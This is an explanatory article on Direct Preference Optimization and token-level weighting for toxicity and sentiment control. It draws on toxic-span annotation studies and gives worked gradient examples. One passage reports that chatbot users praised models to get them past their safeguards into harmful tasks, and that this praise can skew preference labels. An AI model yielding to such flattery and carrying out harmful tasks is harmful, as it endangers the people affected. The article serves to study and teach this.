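# Token-level weighting in preference learning for toxicity and sentiment control

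## What does preference learning do with the words of a response?

Preference learning is a late stage in training a language model. The model can already write fluent text, and its developers want a certain kind of text, such as polite answers or accurate summaries. They collect pairs of responses to the same request, mark the better one in each pair, and adjust the model to make that response more likely and the other less likely. The standard method gives every word in a response equal weight. Token-level weighting methods modify this so that some words count more than others. Toxicity and sentiment (emotional tone) are natural test cases because a single insult or a few warm words may determine how a reader judges the whole text.

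### Tokens, pairs and two copies of a model

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are units of text, such as words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. It writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and one of them comes next. Developers can see the probability the model assigns to each token in a response, even one that somebody else wrote, and all the methods discussed here depend on this.

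A *preference pair* consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. The labels come from people or from another model. The widely used Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset contains about 170,000 dialogues between a person and an automated assistant. Each dialogue ends with two candidate responses and a label for the one that a human preferred (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). The label gives one bit of information per pair and does not identify which phrase made a response worse.

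Training then uses two copies of the same model. Training changes the *policy*, while the *reference model* stays frozen at the starting point, usually a model that has already had ordinary training on example texts of the right kind. The two start out identical, so any change that preference learning makes to the model appears as a difference between their probabilities.

### From comparisons to rewards

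Suppose each response has a *reward* $r(x,y)$, a number for how good response $y$ is as an answer to prompt $x$. Nobody observes this number. What people supply is a winner out of two. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general, links the two:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

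The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 1, that response has a 73% chance, and if it is higher by 3, a 95% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

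Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method, uses this model in two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs, then train the policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The second stage tends to go wrong unless developers penalise the policy for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, and without the penalty the policy may lose variety and settle on a few strange responses that score well.

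### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*. For one choice of next token it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{v} \pi(v)\,\log\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary, $\pi(v)$ is the policy's probability for token $v$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)$ is the reference model's. Logarithms are natural logarithms throughout.

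Suppose a vocabulary has two words, "good" and "bad", and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the policy gives them the same probabilities, both logarithms are zero, and so is the divergence. If training has moved the policy to 0.9 for "good" and 0.1 for "bad", the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37. A smaller shift, to 0.6 and 0.4, gives a divergence of about 0.02. For a whole response, experimenters add up the divergences at each position.

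Training aims to maximise the policy's expected reward minus a penalty, which is a coefficient $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point, while a small one lets it move further away.

### The DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The derivation is short. For any reward function, Rafailov and colleagues start from a known solution: the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, then divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. High-reward responses gain probability and low-reward ones lose it. Solving that relation for the reward gives

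$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and computing it is hopeless in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only their difference. It cancels. What remains is the probability of the human label, written entirely in terms of the two models' probabilities, and DPO trains the policy to make the observed labels as probable as possible:

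$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the chosen response, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. The formula has no KL term because $\beta$, inside the logistic function, now limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. When $\beta$ is large, a small shift in probability is enough to account for the label. The DPO paper uses $\beta = 0.1$ by default.

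### A response's reward is a sum over its tokens

So far the response has been a single object. The model, however, writes it token by token, and the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of the parts. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, which gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

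where $T$ is the number of tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Each term in the sum on the right is a *token reward*: the log of the policy's probability for that token divided by the reference model's. It is positive where training has made the token more likely and negative where training has made it less likely.

With invented numbers, let the prompt be "The film was" and the chosen response "a quiet delight", with each word as one token.

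| Token | Reference model | Policy | Ratio | Token reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| quiet | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| delight | 0.02 | 0.08 | 4.0 | 1.39 |
| Whole response | 0.0004 | 0.00192 | 4.8 | 1.57 |

The token rewards add up to 1.57, which is the log of the whole response's ratio, 4.8. DPO multiplies this sum by $\beta$, so with $\beta$ at 0.1, its reward for the response is 0.157.

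Suppose the rejected response is "one long bore", and training has halved the policy's probability of "bore" and left those of the other two words unchanged. The token rewards then sum to log 0.5, or −0.69. The chosen response's sum is 2.26 higher, and multiplying this gap by $\beta$ gives 0.226. The logistic function converts this to a probability of 0.56 for the observed preference, so the loss for the pair is 0.59. Before training, when the policy and reference model were identical, the probability was 0.50 and the loss was 0.69.

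The next training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues show that the size of the update depends on how badly the current rewards order the pair. Its coefficient is $\beta$ times the probability the model assigns to the rejected response being preferred, which in the example is 0.1 × 0.44, or 0.044. A response's log-probability is the sum of its words' log-probabilities, so the same 0.044 multiplies the contributions of "delight", "quiet" and "a". Because the coefficient varies only between pairs, training can change the probabilities of words that had no part in the judgement.

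A token reward and a KL divergence are easy to confuse because both compare the policy with the reference model at one position. The token reward covers only the token in the response, whereas the KL divergence averages the log ratios of all possible tokens at that position, weighted by their probabilities under the policy. In the two-word example, the token reward is 0.59 for "good" and −1.61 for "bad", while the KL divergence is 0.37 whichever word the response contains.

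The original derivation of DPO gives no reason to treat a token reward as a measure of a word's value, because it treats the whole response as a single choice. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) redid the derivation with each token as a separate choice and arrived at the same loss. They also showed that in a fully trained policy, the token reward, which is the log ratio at that token multiplied by $\beta$, equals the token's immediate reward plus the change the token makes to the reward still to come. A neutral word that leads to praise can therefore have a high token reward before any praise appears. This is reasonable for training, but the tokens with high rewards may not be the words a reader would pick out.

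In *SparsePO*, a paper that proposes learning a weight for each token, Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) trained a model with DPO to write positive film reviews and coloured the tokens by their rewards. The tokens that stood out included a few words with an obvious slant, such as "pretty" (in "pretty good") and "weak", as well as various isolated tokens with no evident bearing on tone.

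### Sentiment control and toxicity

*Sentiment control* means training a model to write text with a given emotional tone, in practice nearly always positive film reviews. In Rafailov and colleagues' setup for DPO, the prompt is the first two to eight tokens of an IMDb film review, and GPT-2-large continues it. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 prompts and formed all six possible pairs from each set of four, giving 150,000 pairs. A sentiment classifier, rather than a person, scored each continuation by estimating the probability that it was positive, and the higher-scoring one in each pair was treated as preferred. Later work, including SparsePO, uses the same setup with small changes.

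The same classifier then grades the trained policy. The experimenter therefore knows the reward function exactly, which is never the case with human preference data, and can plot the reward a method achieves against the KL divergence required to achieve it. But "positive" means whatever the classifier scores as positive, so a policy that has found a phrase the classifier overrates will appear to have succeeded.

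Perspective API, a service that scores online comments, defines a toxic comment in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. It also gives separate scores for other attributes, including insults, profanity, threats and identity attacks. A toxicity score is the probability that people would see the text as toxic. It does not measure how much harm the text does, so a mildly rude comment can score high if the rudeness is unmistakable.

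*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) supplies 100,000 prompts for testing language models. *GLaM* (2021), which introduces a language model of that name, describes how they are used. Each item is a sentence cut in two, the model continues from the first part, and Perspective API scores the continuation for toxicity. The toxicity of GLaM's continuations closely followed that of the prompts, so a toxicity score means little unless readers know which prompts produced it. Perspective's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. After that, researchers will no longer be able to score new text with the system behind many of the older results.

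Preference data usually has no score for toxicity. A person may have rejected a response because it was toxic, unhelpful, wrong or badly written, but the dataset records only the rejection.

### Which words earned the label?

A label on a pair constrains two sums, one for each response, but not how much each word contributes. In the worked example, nearly all of the chosen response's 1.57 came from "delight". A policy that had left "delight" at 0.02 and raised "quiet" from 0.05 to 0.24 would have reached the same total and the same loss, but it would have wrongly learned to treat "quiet" as a sign of a positive review. A single pair cannot rule out such a reading, but the training data as a whole can rule out many of them, since "quiet" will also appear in rejected reviews.

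The person who chose between two responses judged each as a whole, so the label does not show which words led to the choice. Methods that work at the token level therefore have to add an assumption about how individual tokens contribute. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) explicitly assumes that a response's reward splits into token rewards, and notes that the quality of the training data determines how well the computed split reflects each token's contribution. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) suspect that only a small subset of the tokens in a rejected response is responsible for its rejection.

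## Can one toxic phrase decide how people judge a whole response?

Christopoulou and colleagues justify unequal token weights by observing that people's preferences often depend on specific words or phrases. For example, toxic terms lead people to reject a response. This example combines two independent claims, that a text's toxicity sits in a few identifiable words and that those words outweigh everything else in the response. Readers may still prefer a correct answer even if it contains a swear word, its only offensive part. A paragraph of polite contempt may also put everyone off, although no single word in it is offensive.

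### Asking readers to mark the toxic words

Most of the evidence about which parts of a text are toxic comes from people who highlighted words in online comments. SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, made finding these words a task in 2021, and *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers built the data. They started with about 30,000 comments from the Civil Comments archive, each already judged toxic by a majority of at least three raters. New raters, who knew about that judgment, highlighted the word sequences that made each comment toxic. If they thought a comment wasn't toxic, or that all of it should be highlighted, they ticked a box and highlighted nothing. The organisers aimed for seven raters per comment, though some comments had only two. A character counted as toxic if a majority of the comment's raters had highlighted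 it.

The marked stretches, or *toxic spans*, average 13 characters in training comments that average 205. Most spans are single words, and "stupid" and "idiot" occur hundreds of times. Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, calculate that spans make up 13.2% of the average comment. The raters agreed moderately well on where the spans were. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 on a first sample of 35 comments and stayed above 0.55 on later samples of up to 1,000.

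In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) ran a similar exercise on 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three crowd workers classed each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. If the majority chose hate speech or offensive, two or three workers then highlighted the words that could justify the label. This kind of highlighting was borrowed from sentiment classification, where Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko had introduced it in 2007. The workers marked about 5.5 tokens per post, while the average post in the collection has 23. The three most common content words in the highlights for offensive posts occur in 47% of those posts.

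Agreement was lower here, at 0.46 for the label on Krippendorff's alpha, which also puts chance at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.49 for the highlighted words. It also reports on HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, where two experts reached 0.75 on the label but only 0.62 on the words. People can agree on a label and point to different words for it, which complicates any method meant to identify a single set of words behind a label.

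Toxic spans are short in other languages too. *MUTEX* (2026) describes Urdu posts that average seven to nine tokens, in which annotators usually marked less than 30% of the tokens as toxic. About 12% of the posts had more than one toxic span.

Readers can often point to the small part of a text that makes it toxic, but these datasets probably exaggerate how often. Mathew and colleagues used a list of words associated with hateful and offensive language to find their posts, so a toxic post in their data was very likely to contain something to highlight. The SemEval comments have a milder form of the same problem, because raters marked more than 6,000 of the 7,939 training comments as insulting, and an insult usually depends on a particular word.

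### Toxic comments with no agreed span

Toxic texts test the premise when annotators could not agree on any words that made them toxic. The share of such texts varies widely between datasets.

| Collection of toxic texts | Share with no agreed span |
|---|---|
| HateXplain, training posts | about 3% |
| SemEval, training comments | 6.1% |
| SemEval, test comments | 19.7% |
| ToxicSpans | 48.7% |

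The first three rows are based on counts by Schouten and colleagues, excluding HateXplain's normal posts. *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis* (Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues, 2022) is the source for the fourth row. It introduces ToxicSpans, a collection of about 11,000 toxic comments with three raters each. These comments also come from Civil Comments, and the competition used part of the collection, so toxicity itself is unlikely to differ eightfold between the second and fourth rows.

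The SemEval test comments were no milder than the training comments. *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) reports a mean original toxicity score of 0.84 for both sets. Every test comment had at least three raters, while some training comments had two, but it is unclear whether this difference explains the gap.

An unmarked comment may be toxic without containing any toxic word. In one ToxicSpans example, the commenter complains that people from Portland keep moving to California and ruining its culture. But other unmarked comments contain ordinary insults. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* lists one that calls somebody a "despicable piece of trash", and *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) shows another that calls its targets "silver spoon parasites". Raters may have highlighted different parts of these phrases, or some may have missed them.

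Raters may also have doubted that a comment was toxic at all. For ToxicSpans, Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave 87 comments to five annotators each. At least half of the original raters had found each comment toxic, but a majority of the new annotators found only 51 toxic, and all five agreed on just 31. Agreement on which words to mark (kappa) was 0.65 on those 31 comments and 0.48 on all 87. A good deal of the disagreement about words therefore comes from disagreement about whether the comment is toxic. The 48.7% is too high as an estimate of how often toxicity can't be traced to particular words, and HateXplain's 3% is surely too low, given how its posts were found.

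### Adding up merits or applying a veto

Even if readers agree on which word is offensive, that word must still outweigh the rest of the response to decide their judgment. A reader might weigh every good feature against every bad one, or might reject any response with a certain kind of feature, however good the rest is.

*Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (Rozin and Royzman, 2001) uses the term *negativity dominance* for cases in which people judge a mixture of good and bad more negatively than the sum of their judgements of the parts. It distinguishes this from *negative potency*, which means that a bad thing weighs more than a good thing of the same objective size. In the paper's example, losing $100 feels as bad as winning $150 feels good, which shows negative potency. Someone who loses $100 and wins $150 should then feel neither better nor worse off, so feeling worse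 off would show negativity dominance.

A sum of token rewards can account for potency by giving the bad word a larger negative number. But under dominance, no set of separate ratings, however careful, will add up to the reader's judgement of the whole response.

The evidence for dominance varies in quality. Rozin and Royzman cite their own unpublished data, in which people rated a sweater worn by both a liked and a disliked person lower than the sum of their ratings for sweaters worn by each person alone. Studies of how people form impressions of others provide stronger evidence. Solomon Asch began this line of work in 1946 with lists of character traits, and argued that the overall impression is not the sum of the traits. Many later studies found that negative traits count for more when a description mixes good and bad. Lupfer, Weeks and Dupuis (2000) found no such bias when they compared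 wholly positive descriptions with wholly negative ones, which suggests that the effect depends on the mixture. A review by Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) argues more broadly that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones.

Negative behavior does not always carry more weight than positive behavior. Skowronski and Carlston proposed that people give the most weight to behavior that best reveals what kind of person someone is. Dishonest acts are more revealing than honest ones, since dishonest people also tell the truth much of the time. When people judge intelligence, however, intelligent acts are more revealing, so someone who behaves brilliantly once and stupidly three times still comes across as intelligent.

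Applied to a chatbot, this would explain why a single insult could make people reject an otherwise polite answer. A courteous assistant hardly ever insults anybody, so one insult is strong evidence that the assistant isn't courteous. By the same reasoning, a rude response might win if it had the only correct solution to a hard problem. Both are extrapolations, because the experiments concern people, food and clothing, and none asked readers to choose between two paragraphs. Dominance is also weaker than a veto, since a judgement can be worse than the sum of its parts and still be favourable.

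### Five good words and one insult

A small example with invented numbers shows how the two rules can favor different responses. Somebody asks why their bread did not rise. Response A contains five good words, each with a token reward of +1, and the word "idiot", with a token reward of −3. Response B is plain and polite, with one good word that has a token reward of +1. Every other token in both responses has a reward of 0.

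| Rule | Response A | Response B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, insult at −3 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 | A |
| Veto on insults | rejected | acceptable | B |
| Sum, insult at −7 | 5 − 7 = −2 | 1 | B |

In the last row, the sum gives the same result as the veto, as it does whenever the insult's reward is below −4. DPO's token rewards can go that low because they are logarithms, which have no lower bound. If training cuts the policy's probability for "idiot" at that point to a thousandth of the reference model's, the token reward is −6.9 and response A's total falls to −1.9. Multiplying both totals by $\beta$ changes the predicted probability that B wins but leaves B ahead.

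A sum imitates a veto imperfectly. With twenty good words in response A, the insult would need a reward below −19. For a sum to act like a veto for every pair, the penalty has to exceed the most that all the other tokens could contribute. If no token is worth more than 1, no clean response scores below 0, and no response is longer than 500 tokens, then a penalty of 500 is enough. A sum also penalizes each insult separately, which is probably closer to how people judge than a strict veto, which treats one insult and ten alike.

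Standard DPO can already represent a reader who rejects a response for a single word, because the policy can make that word's reward very negative. This weakens one possible argument for token weights. A weight could still help training identify that word, if it is applied to the right token.

### What people choose and what they change

There is less evidence from actual preferences. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) compares the chosen and rejected responses in human preference data and finds that people were more likely to reject the more toxic responses, but that the toxicity distributions of the two groups overlap substantially. Chosen responses had slightly more joy and love in their tone, and rejected ones had slightly more anger. Length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence on their own, and the paper concludes that a combination of factors drives preference.

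The overlap in toxicity scores doesn't rule out a veto. Pairs in which neither response contains an insult would produce overlapping scores however readers judge insults. The informative pairs are those in which exactly one response contains a toxic phrase and the other is no better in other respects, but an average over the whole dataset mixes these with all the other pairs. The average does show that toxic terms cannot explain most rejections, so a method that detects only insults would reveal little about which response people prefer in a typical pair.

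Some users want the toxic answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) finds that, in two collections of real conversations with chatbots, the user messages associated with positive feedback tend to be slightly more toxic than the others. They included many attempts to get round a model's safeguards, in which users praised the model to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks. Treating such praise as a preference label will teach the model that people prefer toxic responses. Annotators who follow a developer's instructions are less likely to give this kind of praise, so the premise that people reject toxic responses describes them better than it describes users in general.

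Polite rewrites of toxic comments provide a different sort of evidence. The team that built ToxicSpans took 2,778 toxic comments that crowd workers had rewritten politely and ran its best span detector on the originals. The detector found toxic spans in 1,354 of them, and in 1,348 of those the worker had changed every detected span. The spans came from a model, so the test is somewhat circular, but such a high rate is unlikely to be an accident. People who want to make a rude comment acceptable change the rude words. The workers had no competing response to choose, however, so the test doesn't show whether they would have rejected the original for those words alone.

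### Toxicity that no single word carries

Every word in "For somebody with your education, that was a good try" is neutral or kind, so adding up fixed word scores would make the sentence a compliment. The raters' instructions for ToxicSpans allowed for such cases, where a message is toxic but no part of it can be singled out. Pavlopoulos and colleagues give the example of a sarcastic post that indirectly claims that people of some origin are inferior.

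In *ToxiGen* (2022), Thomas Hartvigsen and colleagues used a language model to generate about 274,000 toxic and benign statements about 13 minority groups, nearly all of them without slurs or swear words. The dataset shows that a language model can write large quantities of hateful text without words that a blocklist would catch, though its size doesn't indicate how common implicit toxicity is in ordinary use.

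Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs (2021), in *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, point out that a whole expression can sometimes be toxic even though its individual words may not be. Many systems in the competition tended not to mark function words such as "of", even inside an insulting phrase. The organisers found that longer spans were rarer, more dependent on context and harder to detect. Token weights have the same problem, because a weight on one word of such a phrase captures only part of what made the phrase offensive.

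Automatic rewriting of toxic comments gives a rough estimate of how much toxicity lies outside the words people marked as toxic. One system changed every marked span in 62.0% of the ToxicSpans comments that had any, but only 54.7% both had every span changed and passed a toxicity classifier. So about 12% of the comments with every marked span changed were still classified as toxic. This may overestimate the toxicity outside the marked words, because some of the replacements may have been rude themselves. But the calculation also leaves out every comment that had no agreed span.

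Automatic scorers are also less reliable on the implicit cases. In the set of rewritten comments, the classifier gave an average toxicity score of 0.94 to originals in which the detector had found a span, and 0.80 to the rest. If a developer uses such a classifier to label preference pairs or test the trained model, explicit insults will count for more than veiled ones, so a method that concentrates on toxic words will look better than it would to a careful reader.

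### Quotation, reclaimed words and negation

A usually toxic word can also be harmless in context. In one ToxicSpans comment, the commenter doubts that "people are dumb" is the best way to describe the human habit of believing what suits us. The annotators did not agree on any toxic span in that comment, but the best detector in the study marked one. Likewise, a helpful response may have to repeat an insult to explain it, translate it or advise someone who received it.

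How offensive a slur is depends on who says it. Mathew and colleagues note that some words that outsiders use as slurs are part of everyday online language among African Americans, and that others are common in rap lyrics. Their data also provides a rough, unintended test of whether a listed word is enough to make a post toxic. They collected posts using word lists, but annotators classed 39% of them as normal by majority vote, including 64% of those from Twitter and 18% of those from Gab. The lists may have included mild words, and the two platforms attract different people, so the numbers don't isolate the effect of any one term. Still, they suggest that a suspect word alone does not decide how people judge a post.

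Word lists also work poorly outside the collection they were built from, because words marked as toxic on one site are often harmless or absent on another. Schouten and colleagues built one list from HateXplain and another from the SemEval comments, then tested how well each found the toxic spans that people had marked. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of the list's marks that are correct with the share of toxic text it finds, and is 100 for a perfect match. On HateXplain, the HateXplain list scored 64.7 and the SemEval list scored 24.6. On the SemEval comments, the SemEval list scored 59.8 and the HateXplain list scored 13.6.

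Negation is the simplest example of the problem. If "good" is worth +1 and "not" is worth 0, a film review gains a point for calling the acting "not good". The reverse happens with insults. In one of the six exceptions from the rewriting exercise, the worker made a comment kinder by changing "he's not that stupid" to "he's not stupid", which removed "that" but kept the supposedly toxic word "stupid".

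A sum of token rewards can still account for context in principle, because in DPO each token's probability depends on the text before it. The model can give "good" one reward after "very" and another after "not". This is harder when the clue comes later. In "a good film, if you are asleep", the model scores "good" before it reaches "if you are asleep", so the rewards on those last words have to make the whole correction. A weighting method can handle this only if it still counts the later words. A method that drops all but the most emotional token would keep "good" and discard the words that make the phrase negative.

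The span studies give some indication of how much context helps in finding toxic words. On ToxicSpans, a lookup of words that annotators had marked elsewhere in the collection scored 41.0 on F1, while a model that uses the surrounding text scored 63.0. A more selective word list did much better in the SemEval competition, where it scored 65.0 against 70.8 for the winning system. Direct insults are repetitive enough for a good list to find most of them, so a learned weight would have to help with the remaining cases to be worth using.

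### Readers who disagree

People differ in which words lead them to reject a whole response. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues ran two online studies with participants of varied backgrounds and politics. More conservative participants, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Because these participants objected to different words, pooling their ratings with everyone else's doesn't simply average out noise.

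An earlier survey in *RECAST* (2021) suggests something similar, but it is much weaker evidence because respondents reported what they notice online and did not judge any texts. Among non-white users, 16% said they always noticed toxic language, compared with 4% of white users.

Majority voting hides such differences. The ToxicSpans team warns that its majority labels may ignore the opinions of minorities, who may also be a minority among the annotators, so it released each annotator's marks. Muscato and colleagues kept the disagreement during training by giving each word a graded value based on how many annotators had highlighted it, and they graded the labels in the same way. On HateXplain, graded values raised one method's score for matching the annotators' spread of opinion from 0.644 to 0.702, while its accuracy against the majority label fell from 0.696 to 0.687. In the Brazilian data,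 where annotators agreed more, the score for matching their spread of opinion rose only from 0.877 to 0.886.

When several people vote on a preference pair, the single label often doesn't show how they split. If half the readers would reject a response for a mild swear word and the other half wouldn't notice it, no weight on that word is correct for everyone. At best, training can reflect the mix of preferences among the people who labelled the data.

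### Dialect and the names of groups

Detoxifying a language model can make it too sensitive to particular words. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Albert Xu and colleagues found that the usual techniques made models worse at continuing text in African American English and text that mentioned minority groups. They traced the failures to accidental patterns in the toxicity data, where dialect words and group names appeared in toxic examples often enough for the methods to treat them as signs of toxicity.

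Johannes Welbl and colleagues reported a compatible result the same year in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. Simple measures such as filtering the training text lowered automatic toxicity scores, but they also worsened coverage of texts about marginalised groups and of the dialects they speak. After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the classifier when it still gave a text a high toxicity score, so some of the remaining "toxicity" was the classifier reacting to vocabulary. These experiments used older models and did not learn token weights from preference pairs, so they show how the harm can arise more than they predict how large it would be now.

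The same mechanism could operate in preference learning. If a group's name appears in many responses rejected as hateful, a method that selects tokens associated with rejection may select the name. Human annotators also highlight words that are harmless in most sentences. In HateXplain, "white" is one of the three content words highlighted most often in offensive posts. The annotators had presumably marked it as part of a longer phrase, and a method that treats tokens one by one would lose that connection.

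There is also evidence that attention to words can help. Mathew and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the human highlights showed less unintended bias against the communities that hate speech targets. The highlights marked the abuse in a hateful post, and often not the name of the group, as the problem. The benefit seems to depend on where the information about words comes from. People who mark a phrase have understood the sentence, whereas a statistical association between a word and a label may reflect only the topics that hateful writers prefer.

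### When an insult is enough

The idea that one toxic phrase can decide how people judge a whole response is most plausible when the phrase is a direct insult or slur aimed at a person, the competing response is clean and about as useful, and readers agree on what counts as abuse. Annotators can usually locate such words, people change them first when they repair a comment, and research on negativity dominance gives reason to expect that a few compliments won't make up for them. Obscenity is a less certain case, because a swear word may express enthusiasm and readers differ in how much they mind. The idea mostly fails for stereotypes, sarcasm and condescension, where the offence comes from what the whole sentence implies. It can also fail for quoted and reclaimed words, which can appear in a response without causing offence.

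For training, this favours weights that depend on the surrounding text over a fixed list of bad words. It is also consistent with the simpler view that, given enough preference pairs, a model might learn to avoid "idiot" from the ordinary DPO loss without token weights.

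## What goes wrong when every token carries the same weight?

The DPO loss does not specify which words matter. Whether DPO can still learn to avoid "idiot" depends on how the gradient of the loss changes each word's probability at each training step.

### One factor for the whole response

The *gradient* of a quantity lists how fast it rises as each of the model's parameters increases. Training takes small steps against the gradient of the loss. For a single preference pair, the *margin* $m$ is the chosen response's DPO reward minus the rejected one's, and each reward is $\beta$ times a sum of token rewards. The loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, where $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability the model gives to the wrong response winning. The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's log-probabilities have a gradient. The chain rule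 then gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{c,t}\mid x,y_{c,<t}) - \sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{r,t}\mid x,y_{r,<t})\right]$$

A training step subtracts the loss gradient, so it multiplies each chosen token's log-probability gradient by $+\beta\sigma(-m)$ and each rejected token's by $-\beta\sigma(-m)$. The factor $\beta\sigma(-m)$, which was 0.044 in the "quiet delight" example, is the same at every position $t$. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of the method without $\sigma(-m)$ can cause the model to degenerate.

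### The recipe and the insult

Suppose somebody asks for a recipe, and the chosen response is "Here is the recipe you wanted" while the rejected one is "Sure take this recipe you idiot". Treat each word as one token. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so $m$ is 0 and $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, every chosen token gets a factor of +0.05 and every rejected token gets −0.05. The insult therefore gets one sixth of the total weight on the rejected response, and the rest goes to pushing down the probabilities of "Sure", "take", "this", "recipe" and "you". In a rejected response of 200 words with one insult, the insult would get only 0.5% of the weight.

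Equal factors do not produce equal changes, because the gradients they multiply differ in size. A model computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every word in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. Raising a word's logit slightly increases the log of its probability $p$ at a rate of $1-p$. Raising any other word's logit decreases that log probability at a rate equal to the other word's probability. The absolute values of these rates add up to $2(1-p)$, which Dutulescu and colleagues use when computing the weights for GAW-PO. This sum is close to 0 for a word the model was nearly certain to write and close to its maximum of 2 for a very unlikely word.

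The table applies this to the rejected response, with invented probabilities.

| Token | Factor | Probability | Factor × 2(1 − p), without sign | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 19% |
| take | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 21% |
| this | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 12% |
| recipe | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.040 | 9% |
| you | −0.05 | 0.30 | 0.070 | 16% |
| idiot | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.099 | 23% |

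The insult's share rises from 17% to 23% because "idiot" was unlikely. But "take", which is harmless, gets nearly as much for the same reason. This measure also covers only the logits, and the effect on the parameters depends on the rest of the network too.

The push on an unwanted word doesn't fade as the word's probability $p$ falls, since $2(1-p)$ approaches 2 as $p$ approaches 0. Only the pair's shared factor reduces it, and that factor reduces the push on every other word in the pair by the same proportion.

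### Two responses with the same opening

DPO does isolate the insult if the rejected response is "Here is the recipe you idiot". The first five words are now the same in both responses and follow the same text, so their gradients are identical. The update weights one copy by +0.05 and the other by −0.05, so they cancel. At the last position, the update pushes the logit of "wanted" by +0.05 and the logit of "idiot" by −0.05. The pushes on all other words cancel, whatever their probabilities, so token weights could not make the update more precise.

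The gradients cancel only up to the first word where the responses differ. In the original pair the responses differ from the first word, so nothing cancels exactly, even though both contain "recipe you". The gradient for "recipe" after "Here is the" differs from the gradient for "recipe" after "Sure take this". Two responses sampled separately from a model usually diverge early, so most of their words come after the split. A developer could get more cancellation by writing pairs that differ only in their last words, but existing preference data rarely contains such pairs.

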